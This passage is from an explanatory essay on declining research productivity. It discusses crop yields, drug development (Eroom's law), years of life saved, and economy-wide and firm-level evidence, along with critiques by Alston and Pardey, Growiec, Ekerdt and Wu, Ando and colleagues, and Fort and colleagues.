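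The slowdown is only a small part of the fall in research productivity, though. A 52-fold fall is 5.7 halvings and a 12-fold fall is 3.6, and measuring progress in bushels removes only one halving from each. Bushels added each year per researcher still fell about 26-fold if we count only seed research, or about 6-fold if we include crop protection. Most of the measured decline in corn comes from the growth in research effort, which is the same whatever units we use for output.

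The choice of scale could matter more for wheat, whose research productivity halved a little less than twice on the broader count. Bloom and colleagues say that yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so measuring yield growth in bushels might remove as much as half of wheat's decline.

A companion essay in the same OECD volume gives a simplified farming example in which the conclusion depends entirely on the scale used to measure growth, as it did for the imaginary plant breeders. Research effort is constant and yields rise by the same amount each year, so the growth rate falls from 1.5 percent a year to 1.0 percent.

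That example and Bloom and colleagues' figures count research differently. Clancy's figures show that total agricultural research stagnated long after 1980, although its composition changed a great deal. Bloom and colleagues count only research aimed at a particular crop's yield, which for corn grew enormously between 1969 and 2009. The decline in research productivity looks steep if you assume that corn breeders mainly use the results of corn research, but much milder if you assume they draw on agricultural research as a whole.

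### Research that only keeps yields from falling

A chip design from 1990 still works as well as it did then, but a wheat variety from that year may yield less now because the fungi and insects that attack it have kept evolving. Breeding a resistant replacement may only restore the original yield. Agricultural economists call such work maintenance research.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, cite a historical study of American wheat by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode. It found that farmers kept needing new varieties just to hold yields steady as wheat growing moved north and west and its pests and diseases evolved. Yields can therefore stay flat even when a lot of research succeeds.

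The maintenance burden can grow as a field accumulates knowledge. Suppose breeders have 1,000 units of useful knowledge and a tenth of it becomes obsolete each year. They have to produce 100 new units a year to maintain that total, and 130 to increase it by 3 percent. Once they have 2,000 units, the same 3 percent growth takes 260 new units a year, 200 of which only replace what was lost. If they keep producing 130 units a year, their knowledge levels off at 1,300 units.

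Bloom and colleagues divide the net gain in yield by all the research, so this replacement work adds to the research total but not to the measured gain. If pests evolve faster or the climate gets worse, measured research productivity falls even if breeders are as good at their jobs as ever. It is hard to say how much of the decline this explains, because neither of the two research counts isolates maintenance. Breeding for resistance is counted under seeds, and the search for new pesticides is counted under crop protection.

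### Alston and Pardey's critique

Julian Alston and Philip Pardey, who have studied the economics of agricultural research for decades, accept that research has grown much faster than farm productivity. They don't think this shows that researchers have become less productive, and much of their argument is about time.

Bloom and colleagues divide yield growth over the next five years by current research. Alston and Pardey object that research takes much longer to affect harvests and that its effects don't last forever. A new variety takes years to breed, spreads gradually and eventually goes out of use. In the two models that agricultural economists mostly use, the effect of a year's research builds up slowly and then fades to nothing after 35 or 50 years. Productivity depends on the knowledge still in use from decades of past research.

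Allowing for a lag doesn't by itself remove the decline. If research effort has always grown by 4 percent a year, dividing by the figures from 20 years earlier gives the same trend. A lag changes the trend only if the growth of research has sped up or slowed down. For wheat breeding, allowing for lags makes the growth in research look larger. Alston and Pardey find that annual spending, after inflation, rose from under $100 million in the early 1970s to around $135 million in the late 2010s. Their estimate of the knowledge stock rose almost fivefold between 1970 and 2017, because spending before 1970 had been much lower.

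The wearing out of knowledge has larger consequences, but in Alston and Pardey's model constant research still eventually produces no growth. In work with Shanchao Wang, they estimate that doubling the stock of knowledge raises farm productivity by about 24 percent. So they also think that research has to keep growing for yields to keep growing, and they say they would object much less if Bloom and colleagues had claimed only that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

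The statistical case for their choice of lags isn't decisive. When Wang, Alston and Pardey tried a version of Bloom and colleagues' model on American farm data, it implied that more knowledge went with lower productivity, which makes little sense. But several other models with very different lags gave similar estimates of what research contributes. Alston and Pardey say that economists have to choose between these models using what they already know about agriculture.

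Their most direct evidence is a count of wheat varieties. American farmers planted 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About eight new ones came into use each year in the mid-1950s, and about 70 by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at around 200 over roughly the last five decades. If each variety is an idea, wheat breeders have become much better at finding ideas.

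The yield data are less encouraging. Alston and Pardey report that wheat yields grew only linearly over the century, so each new variety in the mid-2010s came with about a ninth as much extra yield as one in the mid-1950s. Some new varieties were bred to keep yields from falling, and others to suit a particular district, so yield alone understates their value. But a count of varieties gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough, and a 1970 law that gave breeders patent-like rights over new varieties may have encouraged them to release more.

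The disagreement about how many researchers work on wheat may matter more than the one about lags. Bloom and colleagues estimate that wheat seed research rose 6-fold between 1969 and 2009, while Alston and Pardey find almost no trend in the number of wheat breeders. If the number of breeders is the right measure, research productivity in wheat fell only about 2-fold, the amount by which yield growth slowed, rather than 12-fold. Both teams had to estimate private research on wheat. Bloom and colleagues used earlier studies to divide private research between crops, while Alston and Pardey relied largely on wheat's share of the value of farm output.

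Alston and Pardey also point to a review of 492 studies, which found that the financial returns to agricultural research are as high as ever. This is good evidence that the research is still worth paying for, but weaker evidence about research productivity. A 1 percent gain is worth more on a large harvest than on a small one, so returns can stay high even if each 1 percent gain takes more researchers. Bloom and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the critique.

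### Yields and research spending up to 2026

American corn and soybean yields set records in 2025. Corn reached 186.5 bushels an acre, up from 179.3 in 2024, according to *USDA reports record US corn production in 2025* (Biofuels Digest, 2026). Soybeans reached 53.0 bushels an acre, while cotton fell 30 pounds to 856 pounds an acre, according to *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (USDA NASS, 2026). USDA's November estimates for 2026 are 179.6 bushels for corn and 53.3 for soybeans, according to the market report *November WASDE* (Tenney, 2026). At 179.6 bushels an acre, another 1.9 bushels of corn is growth of only about 1.1 percent.

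A few harvests are weak evidence of the trend. In a chart of soybean yields from USDA NASS (2026), the average for 2023 to 2025 is 51.4 bushels per acre. Yields grew 0.5 percent a year measured from the 2014 to 2016 average, but 1.7 percent a year measured from the 2011 to 2013 average, which includes a very poor harvest in 2012. Depending on the starting years, one could argue from the same chart that soybean progress has nearly stopped or that it is faster than usual.

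Public spending on agricultural research in the United States has fallen by about a third since 2000, after inflation, though private spending has risen. In a 2025 *Nature* article, summarised in the Crawford Fund's *Global agrifood R&D slowdown and the case for doubling investment*, Pardey and colleagues describe a long slowdown in public and private research investment and partly blame it for rising food prices.

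Slower growth in research should eventually slow the growth of farm productivity, but the timing makes this hard to confirm. Clancy cites evidence that research has its greatest effect on farm productivity after about 20 years. The stagnation in research that began around 1980 should therefore have started to affect productivity around 2000, when USDA's productivity series turns down. The academic group's series turns down in the 1990s, too early for the stagnation to be the whole explanation. If the 20-year lag is right, the cuts in public research since 2000 are only now beginning to have their full effect on productivity.

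## Medicine: new drugs and lives saved

Life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade, so its percentage growth rate falls even when the gains don't slow, as with corn yields. In the United States, life expectancy has risen since 1950 by about 1.8 years per decade at birth and about 0.9 years at age 65. Bloom and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown in either series, though their data end before opioid deaths and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the rise.

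American life expectancy rose faster in the first half of the twentieth century, by about 3.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues still think a straight line is the right description, partly because of longer-run data from Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel. They tracked the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840 and found that it had risen steadily by 2.4 years per decade.

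Medicine is close to the pattern that critics see in AI, where inputs grow exponentially while results grow linearly. An extra year of life isn't obviously worth less at 80 than at 70, so linear gains in life expectancy don't seem disappointing the way slowing percentage growth might.

Bloom and colleagues use a more lenient standard for medicine than for chips and crops. They count research productivity as constant if the same amount of research keeps producing the same number of new drugs or saving the same number of years of life. The imaginary plant breeders who added one bushel per acre every year would meet this standard. When research productivity falls in medicine, the same amount of research is therefore achieving less in absolute terms.

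### New drugs per researcher

The simplest measure of progress in medicine is the number of new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never approved before. Examples include Zocor, for high cholesterol, and Taxol, for several kinds of cancer. The count covers nearly all the important drugs of the past 50 years, but only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes.

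The number of drug approvals showed little trend from 1970 to the mid-2010s, while research effort in the drug industry rose 9-fold. New drugs per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat, but were still 5-fold lower in 2014 than in 1970. The recovery looks especially strong because 2014 was one of the best years for approvals on record. On average, research productivity fell by 3.5 percent a year, halving about every 20 years. This is similar to the rate for wheat when crop protection research is included.

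Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, repeated the calculation using GDP per person instead of the graduate wage. They found a slower decline of 2.4 percent a year, with a half-life of 29 years. The spending data come from an American trade association and leave out research that foreign companies do abroad, but the approvals include those companies' drugs. If foreign companies supplied a growing share of America's new drugs, the figures understate the decline.

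Counting approvals also gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough. *How Many Life-Years Have New Drugs Saved?*, a statistical study of 66 diseases in 27 countries between 2000 and 2013, estimated that each additional drug launched at least 12 years earlier reduced the years of life lost before age 85 by 5.5 percent. The estimate for more recent launches was 3.0 percent. These results suggest that new drugs save lives on average, so the count has some value as a measure, but they don't show whether the average new drug has become more or less valuable since 1970.

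### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell roughly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. They called this decline "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

*Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a Soft Machines blog post about the 2012 paper, puts the average research cost of a new drug at $2.17 billion by 2010, including spending on failures. A 100-fold fall in new drugs per research dollar implies a cost of about $20 million in 1950. The post extends the trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the whole world produces, and describes this extrapolation as ludicrous.

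New drugs per dollar fell partly because researchers' wages rose faster than prices. If the number per dollar halved every nine years, it would have fallen about 17-fold between 1970 and 2007, compared with an 11-fold fall in the number per effective researcher.

The decline is odd because many drug research tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell points out in a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, that the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing. Chemists also learned to test large numbers of compounds automatically. Better tools at one stage of research evidently did little for the stages that limited progress.

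Drug companies could afford the extra research because their profits grew. In the early 1960s, the industry's net income was about twice its research spending. Research spending later grew faster than profits and now exceeds net income. Scannell estimates that the industry's financial returns have fallen since around 2000 and are now comparable to those in other industries. Fast-growing demand funded chipmakers' research, but drug companies have found it harder to keep increasing research spending without hurting their returns.

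### Why a new drug takes more research

Scannell thinks the most important cause is the success of older drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the same medicine as a generic, often for about 10 percent of the branded price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent today. A new drug for a common condition has to compete with cheap pills that already work. Companies therefore move towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

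Companies launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. A chemist could still have a good idea for a new antidepressant, but their employer might not think it worth the money to develop.

Better treatments also make larger trials necessary. Suppose 20 percent of untreated patients die of a disease, and the first effective drug lowers this to 10 percent. A trial needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If a better drug lowers deaths to 8 percent, a trial comparing it with the first drug needs about 3,200 patients in each group, 16 times as many, even though the idea behind it may be just as good. If the better drug had come first, a trial comparing it with no treatment would have needed only about 130 patients in each group.

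Tighter rules explain some of the rise in costs too. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive, but few people would want it back. He also notes that an FDA approval today is different from one in the 1960s. To the extent that companies now have to give stronger evidence, some of the additional research provides greater confidence that a drug is safe and effective, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

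Poor disease models are another likely cause. A disease model is anything researchers use to predict how a drug will affect patients, such as a mouse with a tumour or a dish of human cells. Suppose one compound in every thousand would help patients. A good model might pass every useful compound and 1 percent of the useless ones, so about one in 11 of the compounds that pass would work in patients. A poor model might pass half the useful compounds and 20 percent of the useless ones, so only about one in 400 would work. Testing ten times as many compounds with the poor model would produce ten times as many candidates for expensive human trials, but still only about one in 400 of them would work.

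Scannell argues that the stock of useful laboratory models has got worse. Good models of bacterial infections and high blood pressure helped researchers find good drugs, which later became cheap generics. Companies then had little reason to keep using those models, and were left with diseases whose models predict poorly. They also have little incentive to build better models, because once a trial in patients shows that a new approach works, rivals can use it without paying for the model that led to it. A patent on a new molecule is much easier to profit from. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, even though nearly everyone involved thought the models behind them were inadequate.

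Drug companies may also be repeating each other's failed research. Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, whose work is mentioned in Bloom and colleagues' appendix, suggest that this duplication is a growing problem. A company that doesn't know a rival has already tried an approach and failed may pay to try it too.

None of these explanations requires scientists to have run out of things to try. Scannell says the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and researchers still have plenty of untried biological targets. But it has become harder to find ideas that would improve on existing treatments enough to repay the cost of testing them.

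Past success means that further progress takes more research, whether because good ideas become scarce or because old drugs are hard to beat. The reason may not matter much for predicting how much research the next drug will need, but it matters more for deciding what to do. Better disease models or shared records of failed projects could make research more productive, while a government can't make it easier to improve on generics without making patients worse off.

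### Approvals since 2010

The long decline in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving about 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and that number has roughly doubled since. It approved 46 in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). From 2016 to 2025 it approved an average of about 47 a year, ranging from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018.

If Eroom's law had continued, a drug that cost $2.17 billion in 2010 would have cost nearly $7 billion by 2025, before inflation. But doubling the number of approvals would halve the cost per drug only if total spending stayed the same. Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall.

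Half of the new drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Scannell thinks genetics explains much of the shift toward rare diseases. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model that predicts well. Genetics has been much less helpful for common diseases, in which single genes usually matter less.

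The average new drug now has fewer potential patients, so counting approvals overstates the recovery if we care about how many people benefit. The new drugs may still be very valuable to the patients who need them. In 2025, for example, the FDA approved the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening disease that affects the heart and muscles. It also classed 43 percent of the year's new drugs as the first to work in a particular way, so companies weren't just making small changes to existing medicines.

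Regulation may also have contributed to the recovery. Of the drugs approved in 2025, 72 percent went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review. We can't determine from the approval figures how much of the increase came from these programmes and how much from better research.

### Years of life saved

Bloom and colleagues prefer to measure medical progress by the years of life it saves. This avoids having to decide how many minor drugs equal a breakthrough, and it includes surgery, prevention and any entirely new kind of treatment. To estimate the years saved by progress against a disease, they multiply three numbers:

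- the share of all deaths that the disease causes
- the average number of years lost when someone dies of it
- the percentage fall in the disease's death rate

Suppose people in some group face a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer each year and a 6 percent chance of dying of something else. If these risks never change, they will live another 12.5 years on average, and a quarter of deaths will be from cancer. If the risk of dying of cancer instead falls by 2 percent, to 1.96 percent a year, life expectancy rises by about 0.25 × 12.5 × 0.02 = 0.0625 years, or about 23 days per person. For every 1,000 people, that is about 62 years of life.

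By the same formula, if cancer caused only an eighth of deaths, the same 2 percent fall in its death rate would save roughly half as many years. Researchers could therefore keep reducing a disease's death rate by the same percentage and still save fewer years, because earlier reductions had left fewer people dying of it.

Figures for research spending on individual diseases are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by counting the scientific papers that librarians have indexed under each disease in PubMed, a database of medical research. They also make a narrower count of papers on clinical trials, which test treatments in people.

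Papers are usually treated as an output of research, but paper counts also seem to be a reasonable guide to the number of people doing research. A flood of trivial papers would make research effort appear to grow when it hadn't, but Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was remarkably stable across science during the twentieth century. Papers also seem to have some connection with health. *1 percent increase in local biomedical research publications reduces communitys related mortality* (2022), a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a study of American communities in which a 1 percent rise in a community's publications on a disease was associated with a 0.35 percent fall in local deaths from it over five years.

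The table shows changes from 1975 to 2006 for cancer and from 1968 to 2011 for heart disease. The changes in years of life saved come from comparing research effort with research productivity.

| Disease | Research counted | Research effort | Years of life saved annually | Research productivity | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | Publications | × 3.5 | × 2.9 | ÷ 1.2 | 116 years |
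| All cancers | Clinical trials | × 14.1 | × 2.9 | ÷ 4.8 | 14 years |
| Breast cancer | Publications | × 5.9 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 8.2 | 10 years |
| Breast cancer | Clinical trials | × 16.3 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 22.6 | 7 years |
| Heart disease | Publications | × 5.1 | little change | ÷ 5.3 | 19 years |
| Heart disease | Clinical trials | × 24.2 | little change | ÷ 25.3 | 10 years |

For cancer as a whole, the estimated fall in research productivity depends heavily on how research is measured. Publications rose 3.5-fold while the years of life saved annually nearly tripled, so by that measure productivity hardly fell. Clinical trials rose 14-fold, which implies a 4.8-fold fall. Trials made up about four times as large a share of cancer papers in 2006 as in 1975, so the trial count reflects a shift towards trials as well as growth in total research. The narrow count of corn research had a similar problem. Publications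 seem the safer measure of overall effort, though counting them gives a short laboratory paper the same weight as a trial with thousands of patients.

Research productivity fell sharply for both breast cancer and heart disease on either measure. For heart disease, the number of years saved by medical progress stayed about the same, while publications rose 5-fold and trials 24-fold. Tighter drug regulation can't easily explain the whole decline, because these figures don't depend on FDA approvals and many of the publications don't involve testing a new drug.

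Deaths from heart disease have also fallen for reasons other than research. WIPO's *The Global Innovation Index 2019* (2019), a report by the UN's intellectual property agency, says that American deaths from heart disease have fallen by about two thirds since 1950. It cites estimates that drugs, prevention (including less smoking and better diets) and high-tech treatments such as bypass surgery each account for about a third of the gain. When millions of people stop smoking, the years they gain raise the measured productivity of heart research, even if researchers discovered the dangers of smoking decades earlier. Once most smokers have quit, fewer such gains are left.

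### The rise in cancer research productivity before 1985

The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. The years of life saved annually by progress against all cancers peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Productivity peaked earlier because research was growing throughout.

At the peak in 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over 1. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than 1. For all cancers, years of life saved per trial fell roughly 7-fold from 1985 but only 4.8-fold from 1975, when productivity was lower.

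Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find at first, and harder only later. One discovery might make others easier. For example, a drug that shrinks one kind of tumour could give researchers a method to try on other kinds. During such a period, a constant amount of research would produce faster and faster progress. The idea production function can't describe both periods with a single value of β, since β would have to be negative while ideas are getting easier to find and positive once they are getting harder.

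Delays between research and treatment could produce some of the same pattern. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), a blog post on Bloom and colleagues' article, raises the possibility that researchers are still finding good ideas, but these are slow to become products and spread. In medicine, use of a new drug peaks 8 to 10 years after its launch, according to *How Many Life-Years Have New Drugs Saved?*. Some of the lives saved in the 1980s must therefore have depended on much older research, and some of the trials published around 2000 may have led to treatments that saved most lives after the data end.

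Bloom and colleagues may also exaggerate the rise because they measure cancer deaths by the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis. Finding a tumour two years earlier can increase that share even if patients die on the same day they would have otherwise. Breast cancer screening spread during the 1980s, so earlier diagnosis could account for some of the apparent progress.

For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues use the death rate among people aged 55 to 64, which avoids this problem. Years saved from heart disease rose and fell several times, with no large overall trend. The evidence for a single long rise followed by a fall therefore comes from the two cancer series, which aren't independent because the figures for all cancers include breast cancer.

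## The whole economy, and the dispute over falling research productivity

Chips, crops and medicine are mature fields, and economists chose them partly because good records exist for them, so the rest of the economy could be doing better. Bloom and colleagues also did the same calculation for the whole US economy. Between the 1930s and the period from 2000 to 2014, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year, halving every 13 or 14 years.

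Most of that fall in research productivity comes from growth in research effort, not from slower TFP growth. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell 1.7-fold even though TFP growth didn't slow. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research effort grew.

With β above 3, each doubling of TFP takes more than eight times as much research. Each doubling of transistors took 14 percent more.

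The measure of research effort comes from the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Some of this spending, such as that on films, is rarely meant to raise productivity. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues show that a simple count of American researchers gives a very similar trend. Americans also use ideas from abroad, but the fall in research productivity is about as large or larger when researchers in other rich countries are counted.

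The economy-wide figures are the same in the 2017 working paper and the 2020 article.

### Why the total could mislead

Suppose an economy makes 100 products, each with 10 researchers who improve it by 2 percent a year. A generation later, the population has doubled and the economy makes 200 products, each still with 10 researchers and 2 percent growth. Total research has doubled and growth hasn't changed, so measured research productivity has halved, even though each team is as productive as before.

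Several economists, including Peter Howitt, built models of this kind in the late 1990s to answer Jones's argument that growing research workforces and steady growth contradicted Romer's theory. In their "second-generation" models, growth depends on the amount of research per product, so a government can again raise the growth rate permanently by subsidising research.

Bloom and colleagues tested this idea on single products. If one counts only research on corn, the number of other products added to the economy doesn't matter. Corn research rose at least 5-fold while yield growth fell by more than half, which is inconsistent with a model in which research productivity is constant for each product.

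Case studies of old products would always look discouraging if every product line ran into diminishing returns and growth came from inventing new lines, such as steam power, then electricity, then semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues reply that the economy-wide figures, which also show falling research productivity, cover this possibility because they include the new lines and the people who invent them.

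The two kinds of evidence compensate well for each other's weaknesses, but they leave one possibility open. Research productivity could fall in every old technology and in the national total even if new technologies start out as easy to improve as earlier ones did. This would happen if each technology got harder to improve as it aged and the number of technologies grew with the population. Ruling this out would require comparing technologies from different eras at the same age, which none of the case studies do.

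Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt defended the second-generation theory with national data in 2007. Under that theory, growth stays steady if a country keeps spending the same share of its income on research, whereas under Jones's theory, growth should eventually slow if research effort grows more slowly. Ha and Howitt argued that the growth of American research had slowed considerably since the 1950s, but productivity growth had not slowed to match, and research's share of national income had shown no clear trend.

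One reply to Ha and Howitt's evidence is that growth may take a long time to adjust. This explanation works well if β is small, but with a β of 3, Jones put the time for half of the adjustment at only about 14 years. The evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with the economy-wide estimate of β, if that estimate is taken literally.

The second-generation theory, in which growth depends on research's share of the economy, also has a problem. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reports that American research spending has grown relative to value added as well as in absolute terms. If the theory were right, growth should have sped up.

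### Individual companies in three countries

Company accounts offer a wider but less precise sample than the case studies. Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For each company, they divided average growth in a decade by average research effort, then measured how this ratio changed over later decades. They repeated this using sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as measures of output.

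Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the exercise for Germany and China. They followed the American study's rules for choosing data:

- A company had to appear at least three times in each decade.
- They left out any decade in which a company's output shrank, on the assumption that something other than research was responsible.
- They dropped 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis.

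They also gave more weight to companies with more researchers. The table shows the average annual percentage change in research productivity. The American figures come from the appendix to the published article and use GDP per person to convert spending into numbers of researchers.

| Measure of output | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −10.3 | −7.8 | −27.3 |
| Market value | −8.4 | | −29.3 |
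| Employment | −13.6 | −7.0 | −15.4 |
| Sales per worker | −3.8 | −2.4 | −23.1 |
| Sales of new products | | −3.7 | |
| Average | −9.0 | −5.2 | −23.8 |

Research productivity at American companies falls by about 9 percent a year on average. The 2017 working paper, which used the graduate wage, estimated a fall of around 10 percent a year and found declines at more than 85 percent of companies. The published article also covers manufacturers from the Census, and Ando and colleagues summarise its results for companies as a fall of 8 to 10 percent a year.

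These numbers probably reflect companies maturing as much as ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a young company's sales grow by 20 percent a year with 100 researchers, and a decade later by 10 percent a year with 300. Its research productivity has fallen 6-fold, but most successful companies follow roughly this path. Intel's 347-fold rise in semiconductor research was an extreme example.

The rule about shrinking companies could push the result the other way, because it excludes some research that failed. Sales per worker is the closest of the four measures to productivity, and it gives a much slower fall of 3.8 percent a year. That is close to the 4.4 percent fall for the whole economy with the same wage adjustment, so sales per worker seems a better guide than the average.

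The German data cover 1992 to 2017 and come from a survey that includes many small companies. Research effort grew by only 1.5 to 4.9 percent a year, depending on the sample, but research productivity still halved roughly every 13 years. Boeing and Hünermund think large companies account for most of the fall.

The Chinese data cover listed companies from 2001 to 2019. These companies' research effort grew by more than 20 percent a year, or roughly 8-fold per decade. No large company's growth rate could rise to match that, so research productivity halved about every three years. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating this, since the decline slowed to 7.3 percent a year in the last decade. China was making a one-time change from an economy that grew mainly by investing in capital to one that does a lot of research.

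These replications make it unlikely that the decline is limited to the United States. They don't show whether the method is sound, because they use the same method and so share its weaknesses.

### Laboratories and equipment

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) argue that researchers' equipment may not have kept up with their needs. Their paper, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find? R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, shares its main title with Alston and Pardey's critique of the crop estimates. They estimate how research capital and researchers combined to produce American patent applications from 1968 to 2019.

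Growiec and colleagues find that researchers and their equipment are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 to 0.8. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either limits the whole effort. An observatory that hires twice as many astronomers without building another telescope shouldn't expect twice as many discoveries. Growiec and colleagues conclude that finding ideas takes more sophisticated equipment, which hiring alone won't supply.

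Complementarity seems plausible, but it doesn't remove the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort already includes spending on equipment. In the figures Growiec and colleagues report, research capital grew 3.4 percent a year, while the number of researchers grew 2.1 percent. Including the faster-growing input makes total research effort rise more steeply, so the same TFP growth appears to require even more research effort.

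Their capital series is also a rough measure of equipment, because they build it from the national accounts' figures for investment in research and development, which include researchers' pay.

Their more optimistic results come mostly from measuring output in patents. Patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year between 1968 and 2014. But when they measured output as a growth rate, dividing applications by the number of patents already in force, research productivity fell by 1.3 percent a year. They accept that exponential growth in ideas has become harder to maintain.

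### The ability of researchers

As research expands, it may have to recruit less able people. Suppose the best 1,000 researchers in a country each do 100 units of useful work a year, and the next 1,000 would each do 60. Hiring the second group doubles the number of researchers but raises total output by only 60 percent. Output per researcher falls by a fifth, even if ideas have not become harder to find.

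Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use earnings data to estimate the size of this effect. They conclude that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially, and that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

They also describe this part of the decline as temporary. Average ability falls only while research takes a growing share of the workforce, and that share can't grow forever, whereas diminishing returns from β can continue indefinitely.

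The distinction affects forecasts, because slower growth in research effort implies a lower β. If research effort grew by 3 percent a year after adjusting for ability, rather than 4.3 percent, an estimated β of 3 would fall to about 2.1. The same future growth in research effort would then produce about 40 percent more growth in technology.

Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment should already remove some of this effect if pay tracks ability. As a rough check, they repeated their calculation assuming that the price of talent had risen 1 percent a year faster than the graduate wage. Economy-wide research productivity still fell by 4.1 percent a year. The fall would disappear only if the price of talent had risen about 5 percent a year faster than the graduate wage for more than seventy years. Selection probably explains part of the decline, but is unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

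### Research against rivals

A company may do research mainly to keep up with its competitors. If one phone maker gains $100 million by replacing a rival's product and the rival loses $80 million, the first company's research looks very productive. But the economy has gained only $20 million, and both companies may have spent heavily on research.

Ando and colleagues find evidence of something like this in Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. The same percentage increase in a company's research came with a larger percentage increase in its output in later decades than in earlier ones. The extra output from another dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled.

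Companies should normally respond to such high returns by doing more research until the returns fall to its cost. Ando and colleagues argue that the cost must therefore have risen. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research both fell, so the remaining explanation is that the knowledge research produces loses value faster. If interest is 5 percent and a company's knowledge loses 10 percent of its value each year, research has to earn 15 percent to be worthwhile, or 30 percent if the knowledge loses 25 percent.

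One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program that appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. Lotus replaced it as market leader within a few years, and much of what VisiCalc's makers had learned still worked but lost its commercial value.

Ando and colleagues also ask why managers haven't noticed, if research productivity at their companies is falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Managers may not care about this measure. The same percentage gain is worth more to a company with larger sales, just as it is with a larger harvest, so the company can pay more researchers and still earn the same return.

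Rivalry may well explain why companies benefit from research more than the economy does. It explains the case studies less well, because a bushel of corn or a working transistor counts as output no matter whose sales it displaces. Even in these cases, though, rivals may waste effort by duplicating each other's work.

### Whether ideas still lead to growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth. If something else is holding growth back, they will wrongly conclude that researchers are finding fewer ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to separate ideas from growth by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They matched patents to the records of every private American business with employees from 1977 to 2021.

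Their starting point agrees with the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Inflation-adjusted research spending tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. They then looked for four signs that ideas were getting harder to find.

- *Patents per dollar of research* rose from 1977 to 2017. They fell among listed companies, which earlier economists had mostly studied, but rose across all companies.
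- *The response of patents to extra research* grew stronger. When a company raised its research spending by 10 percent, it obtained about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more by 2016.
- *Patenting after allowing for research inputs* showed a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.
- *The link between patents and growth* didn't weaken. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship was strongest in the later years.

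Growth that patents don't account for did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues can't identify the cause. Regulation and market structure are possibilities, and companies may also be learning less from one another's ideas. Asterisk magazine's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Drug companies may face this problem when they have to compete with cheap generics. If the constraint lies outside research, adding researchers will do less for growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this argument to AI.

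To test whether patents have become more trivial, Fort and colleagues counted "breakthrough" patents and citations from other companies. Both rose relative to research spending, even among listed companies. The steady link between patents and growth is also reassuring. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ones could be more important and harder to find.

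Their data also raise doubts about studies limited to manufacturing, including the one by Ando and colleagues. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s.

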